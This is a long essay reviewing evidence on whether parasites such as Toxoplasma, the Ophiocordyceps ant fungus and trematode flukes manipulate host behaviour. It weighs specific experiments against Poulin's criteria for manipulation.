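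This supports some role for the enzyme, since the engineered strains differed mainly in how much of it they made. The natural strain is a problem for the hypothesis because it made only a normal amount, yet its rats spent more time near cat urine than any others. The researchers suggest that genetic engineering weakened the other strains, as it often does. Even so, something other than the enzyme must account for much of the effect. Extra enzyme can also change behaviour even if the normal amount does not, the same limit that applied to the serotonin injections in amphipods.

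In six rats, Vyas and colleagues found 0.16 cysts per cubic millimetre in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. This was roughly twice the density elsewhere, but they found no significant difference among the nine regions they examined, and the contrast appeared only when they pooled the regions into three groups. The rats' normal response to the shock tone, which depends on the amygdala, is also evidence against serious damage there. Boillat and colleagues later mapped every cyst they could detect in the brains of five mice. Cysts were densest in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and their distribution varied considerably from mouse to mouse. A more recent review, *Adrenergic signaling during parasitic infections*, also describes the parasite as settling in almost every brain region without preference.

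The evidence for inflammation comes mostly from Boillat and colleagues. Mice with more cysts had more of the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, spent more time on the exposed arms of the maze, and spent less time in the compartment with their own smell. The researchers then infected mice with parasites lacking *ASP5* or *MYR1*, genes the parasite needs to export its proteins into the host cell. These mice behaved like uninfected mice or fell between them and mice infected with normal parasites.

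The deletions don't establish that an exported protein changes behaviour, because both also sharply reduced the number of cysts. Deleting a third gene, *MyoJ*, reduced cysts without affecting export, and it also left behaviour normal. Boillat and colleagues accept that they cannot separate a direct effect of the proteins from the effect of a lighter infection. As with *egt* in caterpillars, selection may have favoured these genes for another reason, since genes that help *Toxoplasma* survive in a mouse benefit it whether or not the mouse becomes reckless.

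Inflammation could also explain some of the dopamine findings. Two dopamine receptor genes were less active in the mice with the most cysts, possibly because the mice had lost nerve cells or immune cells had entered their brains.

Ingram's mice are hard to fit into this account, because they lost their aversion completely while their brains showed no remaining inflammation. A short early burst of inflammation may do lasting damage. Ingram and colleagues injected about 500,000 parasites of the weakened strain, while Boillat and colleagues usually injected 200 parasites, so the early immune response may have been very different. Alternatively, aversion to cat urine and general anxiety may change for separate reasons. Giving both sets of tests to mice whose infection had cleared would help distinguish these explanations.

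The hormonal explanation starts from the finding that, in infected rats, cat odour activates brain areas involved in sexual attraction (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011, *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*). Infected male rats are also more attractive to females, according to *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine*. That could help the parasite spread through mating and from mother to young, and it could benefit the male too. If one change in testosterone caused both effects, selection might have favoured the change because it helped the parasite reach mates, and the approach to cats could be a by-product. Comparing infected with uninfected rats cannot show which effect was selected for, and a deletion experiment would first need a parasite gene that affects testosterone.

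### Poulin's criteria

Vyas told Zimmer that, by parasitologists' criteria, it makes sense to see *Toxoplasma* as a manipulator. The answer varies a lot by criterion.

On complexity, Calvo-Urbano and colleagues suggest that infected rats are more active overall but linger when they smell a cat, which would make them easier for a cat both to notice and to catch. But a single loss of fear might cause both effects, since an animal no longer frightened of a smell may well stop to investigate it. The wider set of changes in Boillat's mice, from exploration to a loss of preference for company, looks more like a general disturbance than several changes that work together.

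How well the effect fits the parasite's needs depends mainly on whether it is specific to cats. If infected rodents lost their fear of cats but kept their fear of foxes and dogs, illness would be a poor explanation. The rat experiments suggest this pattern, while Boillat's suggest a general loss of fear. Boillat and colleagues argue that a general loss of fear can still be adaptive for the parasite, because it would help cats catch the mouse and help other predators pick up the parasite and spread it without sexual reproduction. This is possible, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use specificity to cats as evidence of manipulation.

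A parasite that benefits when cats eat its host should also leave the host wary of cats until it has formed cysts, since cats catch it from those. Vyas, Ingram and Boillat all tested their animals three weeks or more after infection, when cysts have generally formed, so their results cannot show whether the animals lose their wariness before cysts form.

There is little evidence that the effect evolved repeatedly. *Eimeria vermiformis*, a related gut parasite that passes from mouse to mouse without a predator, also makes mice less wary of cats. It has nothing to gain from a cat, so this must be a side effect, and the same could be true of *Toxoplasma*. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* cites predation experiments with two other relatives, *Sarcocystis* and *Frenkelia*, whose life cycles resemble that of *Toxoplasma*. These experiments seem to support manipulation, but related parasites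 may have inherited the effect from a common ancestor, so they do not count as independent cases.

### Do cats catch more infected rodents?

The remaining criterion is fitness, and the obvious test is to compare how many infected and uninfected rodents cats eat. Zimmer reported in 2013 that nobody had done this on a large scale. Vyas and colleagues had already called such a comparison "ethically tenuous", and Eisen told Zimmer that it was "almost impossible" to do right, because the result might depend on where researchers released the mice. The American Society for Microbiology's May 2026 overview still says only that the changes "may" increase the chance that a cat eats the host, and it cites no predation experiment with rodents.

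The closest evidence from rodents is that infected rats are more likely to enter traps. This fits their reduced fear of novelty, since a trap is a strange object that smells of food. But a trap is a weak substitute for a cat, which hunts. Wild rats that are bold around new things might also be more likely to catch the parasite in the first place.

Webster told Zimmer that, according to mathematical models, selection can favour manipulation without a large increase in attacks by cats. This makes the experiment harder still. Suppose that cats eat 10 per cent of uninfected rodents and 12 per cent of infected ones. A fifth more parasites would then reach a cat, which would be a large advantage if cats were the main route of transmission. But researchers would need about 3,800 rodents in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.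 A small trial that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence against manipulation.

Some evidence about capture comes from larger animals. According to the American Society for Microbiology, infected hyena cubs approach lions more closely than uninfected cubs and die more often as a result. Lions are cats, so the parasite could benefit if they eat the cubs. Infected wolves are more likely to take risks such as becoming a pack leader, which doesn't obviously bring them closer to cats. If the same general loss of caution explains both, it looks like manipulation in hyenas but like a side effect in wolves. These are associations in wild animals, so boldness might have led to infection rather than the other way around.

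The problem is clearer in humans, because cats almost never eat them. Studies have linked human infection to traffic accidents, aggression, schizophrenia and, among 16,000 Danish women, starting a business. Laura Knoll, a microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asks whether risk-takers are just more likely to eat undercooked meat, which can carry the parasite. In *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, infected men found cat odour more attractive than uninfected men did, and infected women found it less attractive. Even if infection caused these differences, selection on the parasite could hardly have favoured them for their effects in modern humans. At most, they are left over from an effect that evolved in other hosts, or in our ancestors when large cats hunted them.

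### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Recent reviews do not agree on one account. *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* calls the fatal attraction theory controversial but says there is little doubt that the parasite can affect rodent behaviour. According to *Toxoplasma-induced behavior changes*, reports conflict on how infection affects dopamine. The American Society for Microbiology describes infected rodents as less averse to predators, "not just cats", but attributes their attraction to cat urine to a "hijacker". Webster still defends manipulation, and the title of her 2025 account in *Who makes the decisions?* refers to "Fatal Feline Attraction".

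Her group next plans to measure dopamine in the brains of infected rats and to compare natural strains that make different amounts of the enzyme. Comparing strains could show whether wild parasites have the heritable differences that selection needs, which deleting or adding genes in a laboratory cannot show. In 2013, Vyas was uncertain whether the effect still benefits the parasite. Cats and rodents now live largely around people, with plentiful food and shelter, and he thought that the change in behaviour "could be a historical legacy rather than a present adaptation". If he is right, even a perfect predation experiment with today's cats could not settle whether the change evolved because it helped the parasite.

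## How does the Ophiocordyceps fungus move ants, and was the effect selected?

Researchers find it hard to measure what *Toxoplasma* gains from changes in its host's behaviour. This is easier with a parasite that reproduces from its host's corpse, because they can move the corpse. *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect carpenter ants and some of their relatives. An infected worker leaves its nest, bites into a plant and dies there with its jaws locked. Biologists call this the death grip, and some of the most detailed fieldwork on it studied the ant *Camponotus leonardi* in a rainforest in southern Thailand.

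### From infection to death

A worker ant becomes infected when a spore sticks to its outer skeleton during foraging. The spore germinates and bores through, and the fungus multiplies inside the ant's body. Dopp and de Bekker (2025), in *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, describe infected ants that lose their daily rhythm of foraging, wander, and communicate less with their nestmates. After two or three weeks they begin to climb. The fungus can reproduce only if the ant dies outside the nest, because ants quickly remove their dead and the fungus needs at least a week or two on the corpse before it starts to form sexual spores.

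*Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes the last hours of infected ants. Healthy *C. leonardi* live in the canopy and come down only along well-defined trails, so the researchers searched low plants for workers walking alone. They found 21, all between 9.30 am and 12.45 pm, and later confirmed that every one was infected.

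Researchers watched 12 infected ants for 20 hours in total. The ants had convulsions at irregular intervals and often fell to the ground, then got up, walked on and climbed another small plant. The researchers could count leaves for eight of the ants, which crossed 99 on average before biting. All the ants bit within three metres of where they had been found. The 16 bites that the researchers timed came close to solar noon, when the sun is highest. For comparison, the researchers took 13 ants from a trail and put them on the ground. None of these had convulsions. Twelve walked to a tree and climbed back towards the canopy after a median of 28 minutes, and a spider caught the other.

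Hughes and colleagues suggest that the convulsions benefit the fungus by preventing infected ants from climbing back to the canopy. But falling over is also a common symptom of illness. *Consequences of "zombie-making" and generalist fungal pathogens on carpenter ant microbiota* reports that ants dying of *Beauveria*, a fungus that infects many kinds of insects and does not manipulate them, could not walk more than a few steps without falling. They ended up on their sides, moving their legs, whereas ants with *Ophiocordyceps* got up and climbed again. The convulsions may therefore be an ordinary symptom that happens to keep the ant low, while the climbing and biting need another explanation. Hughes and colleagues also began following each ant when it was already near the ground, so they did not see how it came down from the canopy.

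An ant may live for up to six hours after it bites the leaf. Within a day of its death, fungal threads grow out of its joints and feet and fix it to the leaf. A stalk starts to emerge from the back of its head as early as the second day, and after a week the stalk is about 10 millimetres long, almost twice the length of the ant. Spores later shoot from the stalk onto about a square metre of ground below, where other ants may pick them up. Dead ants collect in "graveyards", which in places hold more than 25 per square metre.

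### Moving the dead ants

Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, recorded where 51 *C. leonardi* ants had died at the Thai site. All were on the undersides of leaves, nearly always attached to a vein. They were on average 25 centimetres above the ground, while the one nest the researchers reached was about 15 metres up.

The heights seem to have varied widely, although Andersen and colleagues call them remarkable for their "little variation". The 2.46 centimetres given with the average is its standard error, not the spread of the heights. With 51 ants, it implies a standard deviation of about 18 centimetres, so ants at 10 or 40 centimetres must have been fairly common. The leaves also tended to be on the north-north-west side of the plant, but only loosely. On a scale where 0 means no preferred direction and 1 means that every leaf was in the same direction,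 the result was 0.32.

Still, this band is narrow compared with the 15 metres between the ground and the nest, and the air there was cooler and more humid than five metres up or higher. An ant may not need to measure height to end up there. Most undergrowth plants at this site are saplings less than a metre tall, so an ant that kept falling and climbing the nearest plant would usually be low down when it bit.

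The researchers then moved newly dead ants on which the fungus was already growing. They put 16 on the ground, beside seven healthy ants killed by freezing. Within a day, all seven frozen ants and 14 of the infected ones had disappeared, probably because scavengers took them or rain washed them away. The fungus grew abnormally on the other two, which also disappeared within days. The researchers also moved seven infected ants, still on their leaves, to a sheltered platform 15 metres up. None of these disappeared, but their fungus was grey instead of brown, stopped growing by the end of the second week and never produced a stalk. Andersen and colleagues conclude that dying outside the usual zone probably reduces the fungus's fitness to zero.

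This experiment tests fitness more directly than predation tests do, because in those tests infected and healthy prey may differ in more than the behaviour in question. Here, the researchers compared only infected ants that had already bitten a leaf, so differences in the fungus's growth could not result from how ill the ants had been or what they were like before infection. In terms of Price's equation, the researchers set *z*, the place of death, by hand and then observed a large part of *w*, the fungus's success. The *egt* experiments on caterpillars changed *z* through a gene but did not measure *w*.

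Handling might have caused some of the damage, because Andersen and colleagues describe no ants that they picked up and put back at 25 centimetres. Height was also not the only difference between the groups, since the ants on the ground had lost their leaves and those in the canopy sat on a board under a metal plate. The researchers compared the usual zone only with the ground and the canopy, so they did not show that 25 centimetres is better than 80. Testing that would have been useful because the same fungus also infects ants of the genus *Polyrhachis*, which died at an average of 78 centimetres and at much more variable heights. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the fungus is less well adapted to this rarer host, but they do not know whether it does worse there.

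The experiment also does not show whether the fungus's need for damp air or the ants' place of death came first. The ants might have died near the ground for some other reason, and selection might then have favoured fungi that grew well there. The need for damp air probably came before the death grip, though, because fungi that infect insects generally need very humid air.

Light may also affect where an ant dies. In *Do zombie ant fungi turn their hosts into light seekers?*, Andriolli, Ishikawa and Vargas-Isla (2019) reported that patches of forest they had shaded contained fewer newly dead ants than unshaded patches. The ants in the shade seemed to have climbed higher, as they would if they were climbing towards light, and fewer of them produced fruiting bodies, the structures that bear the spores. But the fungus also seems to need some light, so this experiment cannot separate the effect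 of the ant's position from the effect of shade on the fungus.

### Muscle, brain and secreted compounds

Hughes and colleagues also cut thin sections through the heads of ten ants that were biting leaves. Fungal cells filled every head, and the jaw muscles had wasted. The muscle fibres were stretched and often detached, and they contained fewer mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The jaws had worked normally until shortly before the bite, since infected ants were still cleaning their legs and antennae with them. The wasting is therefore a much better explanation for why an ant does not let go than for why it bites. The researchers suggest that ants bite veins because veins stand out from the leaf, and the ridge itself may prompt the bite.

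Six years later, Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues examined ants of another species, *Camponotus castaneus*, at the moment of the bite (*Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, 2017). They photographed very thin slices of the ants with an electron microscope and trained a computer model to distinguish fungal cells from ant cells. They found the fungus throughout the body but found none in the brain. Hughes and colleagues had seen fungal cells only between the muscle fibres, but in these ants some had entered the fibres, and others had joined into networks around the muscles.

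Fredericksen and colleagues infer that the fungus controls the ant's body from outside the brain. In Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite*, David Hughes, the senior researcher, compared it to a puppeteer pulling strings. The images do not show that the fungal networks pull on anything, and the researchers suggest that the fungal cells may be foraging together. It's hard to see how an ant could cross 99 leaves and climb sapling after sapling if its own nervous system were not coordinating its legs. Hughes acknowledged that the fungus may alter the brain chemically, and he proposed that it might preserve the brain so that the ant survives long enough to bite.

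If the fungus affects the brain without entering it, it presumably does so through substances it secretes. Charissa de Bekker and her colleagues have been looking for these for more than a decade. *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* (2014) examined the compounds the fungus secretes, and *Gene expression during zombie ant biting behavior* (2015) examined gene activity in both fungus and ant. Later work by the group examined the chemistry of ants' heads during the climb and used machine learning to predict which fungal proteins bind to which ant proteins. These methods identify candidate substances, but any of them may have nothing to do with behaviour, since the fungus needs to secrete many compounds just to feed on the ant. Dopp and de Bekker add that the studies used whole heads, which hides any differences between parts of the brain.

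The group has now tested one candidate in ants. *The First of Us*, a preprint by Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025), describes a small protein that the fungus *O. camponoti-floridani* secretes. Its gene was about 350 times as active in fungus inside climbing ants as in fungus growing in a culture medium. The fungus and the ant are both difficult to modify genetically, so the researchers used yeast and nematode worms to find out what the protein binds to. It bound to a scramblase, a protein that moves fatty molecules across cell membranes and is common in the worms' sensory organs. It also bound to a similar ant scramblase.

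The researchers then injected the protein into healthy carpenter ants. These ants spent more time than controls near pads soaked in citronella oil, which normally repels insects. They also touched other ants with their antennae less often and clustered less with their nestmates. Ants whose scramblase the researchers had reduced also spent more time near the citronella, which suggests that the protein works by blocking the scramblase.

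Beckerson and colleagues call the protein the first *Ophiocordyceps* molecule directly linked to a change in ant behaviour. An ant that cannot smell its nestmates may well be more likely to leave them, so the protein could contribute to the early stages of the sequence. But the researchers did not test whether injected ants climb or bite, and they found no effect on how the ants moved. They also did not remove the gene from the fungus, so they don't know whether infected ants would behave differently without it. Very similar proteins occur in related fungi, including *O. sinensis*, which infects caterpillars. Caterpillars do not have nestmates to recognise, so selection may first have favoured the protein for some other effect, though it could since have taken on a new role in ants.

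### Fossils, twigs and other fungi

Ants in the death grip leave distinctive bite marks. On 27 of 29 modern leaves from which Hughes and colleagues removed dead ants, the bite had cut into the vein. *Ancient death-grip leaf scars reveal ant–fungal parasitism* (Hughes, Wappler and Labandeira, 2010) identified the same kind of scar on fossil leaves. If the identification is right, the death grip is ancient and the fungus has had a very long time to benefit from it. But these fossils preserve neither the fungus nor the ants, so the identification holds only if nothing else made the scars. Even if the death grip is ancient, it could be a side effect, since a symptom that did the fungus no harm could last just as long.

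Differences between living species are better evidence of selection. According to *Fungi That Infect Insects*, infected carpenter ants bite leaves in rainforests and twigs in temperate woods. *Evidence for convergent evolution of host parasitic manipulation* (2018), by Loreto, Araújo and colleagues, tested whether environmental change had altered the manipulated behaviour over evolutionary time, and reported evidence that it had evolved convergently. A twig probably helps because it stays up in winter. Fruiting can take months, and an ant attached to a leaf that fell in autumn would end up on the ground, where the relocated ants fared badly. If separate lineages of fungus switched from leaves to twigs when their forests became seasonal, illness would be a poor explanation, because there is no obvious reason for the symptoms of an infection to change when trees start shedding their leaves.

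Some infected ants in the Amazon bite moss, and Labcompare's *Team Finds Amazon's ‘Zombie-Ant’ Fungus Inside Forest Moss, Too* reports that the fungus also lives inside the moss species they bite. The research team suggests that the plant may help to shape the ants' behaviour. Biting the moss might also benefit the fungus in a way that the Thai experiment did not measure. But the team describes the fungus as widespread in the surrounding moss. If so, ants would often bite moss containing the fungus just by chance.

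Unrelated parasites also make insects climb or grip plants before they die. Examples include baculoviruses in caterpillars and *Pandora*, a fungus of European wood ants whose last common ancestor with *Ophiocordyceps* lived more than 500 million years ago. *Entomophthora muscae*, a fungus in the same broad group as *Pandora*, makes flies climb at around dusk. Its spores form quickly on the fresh corpse and benefit from the humid night air. Ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps* bite at noon, and their death grip has to hold them in place for weeks. The timing therefore seems to suit each fungus, although nobody has shown that biting at noon is better for *Ophiocordyceps* than biting at another hour.

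Biologists know more about how *Entomophthora* works because it infects fruit flies, for which they have excellent genetic tools. In *Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen*, the fungus had entered the brain or nerve cord of four out of five flies within 48 hours. *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in ‘zombie’ Drosophila* reports that, in climbing flies, 27 to 41 per cent of the fungal cells in the brain were in a region containing neurons that connect to a hormone gland, the corpora allata. Very few were in a region that helps to control movement.

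Dopp and de Bekker describe experiments on this circuit. The gland releases juvenile hormone, which affects insects' development and behaviour, and neurons in the fly's daily clock influence the neurons that connect to the gland. Silencing or activating some neurons of either type changed how much flies climbed. Interfering with the small group of neurons that generates the daily rhythm did not, so the fungus does not seem to act on the core of the clock. Reducing two signalling molecules in the clock neurons also reduced climbing, but flies without the receptors for those molecules climbed about as much as others, so the exact signal remains unknown.

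These experiments suggest that the fungus triggers a circuit the fly already has, which would make the manipulation at least partly passive. *Ophiocordyceps* could do something similar to its ants by a different route, using secreted compounds, since *Mechanisms behind the Madness* reports that the fungus does not enter nervous tissue until the ant has died.

Similar behaviour in unrelated hosts would be weaker evidence of convergence if most dying insects climbed. Evidence from ants infected with *Beauveria* suggests that most do not. But *Beauveria* kills in days, while *Ophiocordyceps* takes weeks, so the two infections may differ in more than manipulation. A fungus that killed ants slowly but did not benefit from their climbing would be a better comparison.

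### The death grip and Poulin's criteria

The death grip fits all four of Poulin's criteria well. It is complex, because it works only if the ant leaves the nest, climbs, bites and loses the use of its jaws in that order. It suits a fungus that has to keep a corpse in damp air for weeks. Similar behaviour has evolved several times, and the relocation experiment measured a benefit to the fungus. Few other cases have evidence this good on even two criteria.

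Some of these steps are better evidence than others that the fungus evolved to cause them. Leaving the nest could be an adaptation of the ant, since a sterile worker passes on its genes only through its relatives and may protect them by dying elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues reply that an ant that dies where its colony forages may still put its relatives at risk. The convulsions may be a symptom of illness. The bite is the hardest step to explain as either an adaptation of the ant or a symptom. Healthy ants of this species do not bite leaves, and an ant could protect its nest by dying on the ground, where the fungus would be unlikely to produce spores.

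No one has yet found a fungal gene whose removal stops infected ants from biting. To test a candidate, researchers could delete the gene, infect ants with the altered fungus, and check whether they still climb and die attached to a plant. Restoring the gene should then restore the behaviour, as restoring *egt* did in caterpillars. If the researchers also left the dead ants in the forest and counted the fungal stalks, they could measure the gene's effect on both the ants' behaviour and the fungus's success. Comparing fungi from different forests would show whether the gene varies in the wild. The main obstacle is the lack of good tools for altering the genes of *Ophiocordyceps*.

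## Do trematode worms steer their snail hosts?

Research on the ant fungus lacks a comparison parasite that kills its host as slowly but gains nothing when the host climbs. Trematodes, or flukes, allow something close to this comparison, because several species of these parasitic flatworms may infect the same kind of snail and benefit from different snail behaviour. Nearly all trematodes begin life in a snail, where they multiply asexually and often stop the snail from reproducing. Some then need a bird to eat the snail, while others leave it as swimming larvae and infect a second intermediate host, such as a fish or a crustacean.

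### Leucochloridium

The most famous fluke, *Leucochloridium paradoxum*, lives in amber snails and matures in songbirds. It packs its larvae into long, brightly banded broodsacs. By day the broodsacs push into the snail's tentacles and contract 60 to 80 times a minute, which makes them look like crawling caterpillars. The zoologist von Siebold suggested in 1853 that this resemblance might lead birds to eat them.

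Popular accounts also say that the worm changes the snail's behaviour. National Geographic's *New Study Upholds Reputation of Classic Parasite* recalls a television series in which a flycatcher eats an infected snail and David Attenborough explains that such snails stay in the open when healthy ones crawl back into the undergrowth. In *Do Leucochloridium sporocysts manipulate the behaviour of their snail hosts?*, Wesołowska and Wesołowski traced this claim to remarks from 1922 and 1931 about a related species, and they knew of no tests of those remarks.

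They also point out that the colour and the pulsing belong to the worm, not the snail. In Dawkins's terms, the broodsac is ordinary phenotype, like a thorny-headed worm's proboscis. If birds do mistake it for a caterpillar, the worm has evolved a lure, but it could have done so without affecting where the snail goes.

In May and June 2013, the two researchers watched 30 snails with pulsing broodsacs in a Polish forest, each for 45 minutes alongside three nearby snails of similar size that showed no sign of infection. The infected snails sat about a third higher in the vegetation and in brighter light. Fifty-three per cent of them were fully exposed every time the researchers recorded their position, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Only 27 per cent of the infected snails stayed in one place throughout, compared with 61 per cent of the others.

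The way the researchers found the snails could explain much of this. They walked through the forest looking for pulsing broodsacs, which are easiest to see high up and in good light. They then searched the surrounding plants down to the ground for snails to compare. This search would find a healthy snail under a low leaf but would probably miss an infected one there, especially if its broodsacs were not pulsing. The difference in movement is harder to explain this way, but the 1931 account described infected snails of the related species as "extremely sluggish". Biologists could call either sluggishness or restlessness helpful to the worm, so the prediction that infected snails would move more was not a severe test.

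There is even less evidence about birds, and it is older. In 1874, Zeller offered broodsacs to captive insect-eating birds, which tore them out of the tentacles and swallowed them, sometimes after beating them against a perch as they would a caterpillar. This shows that birds eat the sacs, but not that wild birds find infected snails more often than healthy ones. Wesołowska and Wesołowski knew of no study that documented songbirds attacking infected snails, and called the situation "quite embarrassing". Their own study recorded no attacks either, but Science in Poland reported it under the headline *Parasite exposes snail to bird attack*. Stumbo and Poulin (2016) were more careful and wrote that the resemblance to caterpillars "presumably" increases predation.

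An experiment like the one that moved dead ants could test both claims. Researchers could tether infected and healthy snails side by side, in high, bright places and in low, dark ones, and use cameras to record which ones birds took. To avoid the sampling problem, they could also collect and dissect every snail from a set of plots, including those in the undergrowth.

### Microphallus and the New Zealand mud snail

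*Potamopyrgus antipodarum* is a small freshwater snail from New Zealand. One of its flukes, which most of the research calls *Microphallus* and taxonomists now call *Atriophallophorus winterbourni*, forms cysts inside the snail and stays there until a duck or other waterfowl eats the snail. According to *The Complex Interplay of Parasites, Their Hosts, and Circadian Clocks*, Levri and Lively reported in 1996 that snails with infective worms were on top of rocks early in the morning, when ducks feed, and under the rocks for the rest of the day. Fish also eat these snails, but the worm cannot mature in a fish.

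Levri, Lunnen and colleagues (*Parasite-induced alteration of diurnal rhythms in a freshwater snail*, 2007) looked for a change in snail behaviour at about nine in the morning, because waterfowl feed mostly before then and fish mostly after. They measured how far snails moved in light and darkness, and whether they tended to move downwards. Snails with *Microphallus* differed from uninfected ones in the early morning but not in the late morning. Snails with other parasites behaved like uninfected ones at both times.

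This pattern suits the worm better than any single change in position would, since the snail is exposed when the right predator is feeding and hidden when the wrong one is. For a general illness to produce the same pattern, its effects would have to come and go each morning. That could happen if infected snails were hungrier and stayed out longer to feed after the night.

Levri's *Parasite-induced change in host behavior of a freshwater snail* (1999) tested whether hunger explains why infected snails stay on top of rocks. When he removed the food there, uninfected snails retreated underneath, while those with *Microphallus* stayed on top. This counts against the idea that infected snails are there only to eat, but a very hungry snail might also search a bare rock for longer before giving up. A more direct test would be to feed infected snails as much as they could eat and check whether they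 still came up in the morning.

The same study addressed castration, which might change how a snail feeds because a sterile snail has no eggs to provide for. Castration also makes a host adaptation less likely, since a sterile snail, unlike a worker ant, has no colony to protect. Levri found that snails carrying *Microphallus* were on top of rocks during the day less often than snails carrying two other groups of castrating parasites. If castration alone determined where snails went, all three groups should have behaved alike. The direction of the difference is surprising if *Microphallus* simply sends snails upwards, but it makes sense if the worm also benefits when the snail hides from fish. Research on California horn snails also suggests that castration need not have much effect on position. Horn snails castrated by flukes stop mating, but researchers could not otherwise tell them from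 healthy snails by their behaviour or where they lived.

### A choice of depth

In Lake Alexandrina in New Zealand, *Microphallus* can infect more than half of the snails in water less than 50 centimetres deep, but usually well under 10 per cent of those in deeper water. The worm may move infected snails towards the shore, where surface-feeding ducks can reach them. Snails near the shore may also swallow more of the worm's eggs, which are in duck droppings.

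Feijen, Buser and colleagues (2023), in *Parasite infection and the movement of the aquatic snail Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, tried to separate these explanations by letting snails choose their depth. They laid ten mesh tubes, each five metres long, down the slope of the lake bed from a depth of 0.8 metres to 2.8 metres. They released about 800 snails at the deep end of each tube, because infected snails move slowly and might have piled up at the shallow end if released there. Algae had grown in the tubes beforehand, so they turned half of the tubes around in case one end had more food. After 11 days, with a storm approaching, divers sealed each tube into sections to keep the snails where they were.

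The researchers discarded one faulty tube and dissected 1,411 snails from the others. *Microphallus* had infected about 11 per cent of the snails they released. At the shallow end, 35 per cent of the snails were infected, compared with 6 per cent in the middle and 3 to 5 per cent at the deep end. They estimated that 89 per cent of the infected snails had reached the shallowest metre of the tubes. Turning the tubes made no clear difference.

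*Notocotylus*, another fluke in the same snails, showed no such pattern. Its larvae swim out of the snail and form cysts on plants and shells, where ducks swallow them, so it doesn't need a duck to eat the snail. A snail can release these larvae for up to eight months, so its early death might even reduce the worm's success. The contrast helps address the experiment's main weakness, which is that the snails had caught their infections in the wild. If some snails had always preferred shallow water and caught more parasites there, we might expect snails with *Notocotylus* to have gone up the tubes too. But this argument assumes that snails catch both worms in the same places, and *Notocotylus* may be more common in diving ducks, which feed further out.

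The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the effect of the infection's age. Only four of the *Microphallus* infections were too young to infect a duck, and all four were at the deep end. If young infections had been equally common in every section, the chance of this would have been only about 2 per cent. But four snails is a small sample, and they may just have stayed where the researchers released them. The tubes also didn't reach water less than half a metre deep, where most dabbling ducks feed, and none of these experiments counted how many snails ducks ate.

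### The marine mud snail

Some flukes need the snail to be in a particular place but do not need anything to eat it. The snail *Ilyanassa obsoleta* lives on tidal flats, and Curtis reported in 1987 that most of those he found high on beaches and sandbars carried the fluke *Gynaecotyla adunca*. This fluke's next hosts are crustaceans that live partly on land. *Parasite transmission in the intertidal zone* (Curtis 1993) describes how infected snails repeatedly travel to the upper shore, where the larvae that leave them can infect those crustaceans.

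The destination suits the worm well, and repeated journeys are harder to explain as an accident than a single stranding by a wave. The evidence that infection causes the journeys is weaker, because a snail that already tended to go high up the shore might have caught the worm there. Miller and Poulin (2001) note that some trematodes cause periwinkles to move down the shore and others cause them to move up it. General illness does not easily explain these opposite effects, though different trematodes might damage a snail in different ways.

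### A predation test in killifish

The snail experiments show where infected hosts go but not what eats them. The best predation test on a trematode used a fish host. *Euhaplorchis californiensis* leaves its horn snail as a swimming larva, enters a killifish and forms a cyst on the fish's brain. One fish can carry more than a thousand of these cysts. The worm matures after a bird eats the fish.

Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, watched killifish in an aquarium without knowing which were infected. In half an hour, 18 infected fish averaged 21 conspicuous movements each, such as darting to the surface or turning a silvery side upwards, compared with 5.3 for 6 uninfected fish. The researchers then put 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish in each of two lagoon pens, one open to herons and egrets and the other netted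 to keep them out. After 20 days, the netted pen still held 91 infected and 50 uninfected fish, and the open pen held 44 and 49. Using the netted pen to account for fish that died or escaped for other reasons, the researchers estimated that birds had eaten 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected ones.

They calculated that infection made a fish about 31 times as likely to be caught at any moment. That figure depends on birds having eaten only one uninfected fish, and it would have been about half as large if they had eaten two. Assuming that birds took every missing fish in the open pen gives a more cautious estimate of about ten times, which is still very large. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) call the effect perhaps the strongest in the literature and cite an earlier review of eight studies in which infection raised predation by 1.62 to 7.5 times.

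All the infected fish came from one marsh and all the uninfected ones from another estuary, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Comparing fish within the infected marsh partly avoids this problem. There, birds ate an estimated 10 of the 45 fish with fewer than 1,400 cysts and 37 of the 46 with more. But the same pattern could also appear if bolder fish caught more worms, or if another parasite was responsible. All the infected fish that the researchers dissected after the aquarium test also had a second species of fluke in their livers.

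For *Experimental infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a small cyathocotylid increase conspicuous behaviors* (2023), Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues hatched killifish in the laboratory and exposed them to the worm 52 times over seven months. Averaged over all their measurements, infection increased conspicuous behaviour 1.8-fold. The total number of conspicuous movements rose 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in the original 1996 study, and a statistical model that ignored infection fitted these totals about as well. Infection therefore probably changes the fish's behaviour, but perhaps by much less than the original study suggested.

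Weinersmith and colleagues offer some reasons for the difference. Their fish were undisturbed, while those in 1996 could probably see people watching them and were disturbed by a net catching their companions. Earlier work had found that infection blunts the fish's usual serotonin response to stress, which might otherwise make it freeze, so infected fish may behave most oddly when attacked. The laboratory fish were also only about 2.2 centimetres long, against 6 centimetres in the lagoon. Many predatory fish can eat a killifish that small, and the worm dies if they do, so selection may have favoured worms whose effects appear only in larger fish. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

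Experimental infection with a fluke that lives in muscle increased the fish's conspicuous behaviour at least as much as infection with the brain fluke, so a worm does not need to reach the brain to have such an effect. Both flukes benefit if a bird eats the fish, so selection could have favoured the effect in each of them, but fish may react in similar ways to many kinds of heavy infection.

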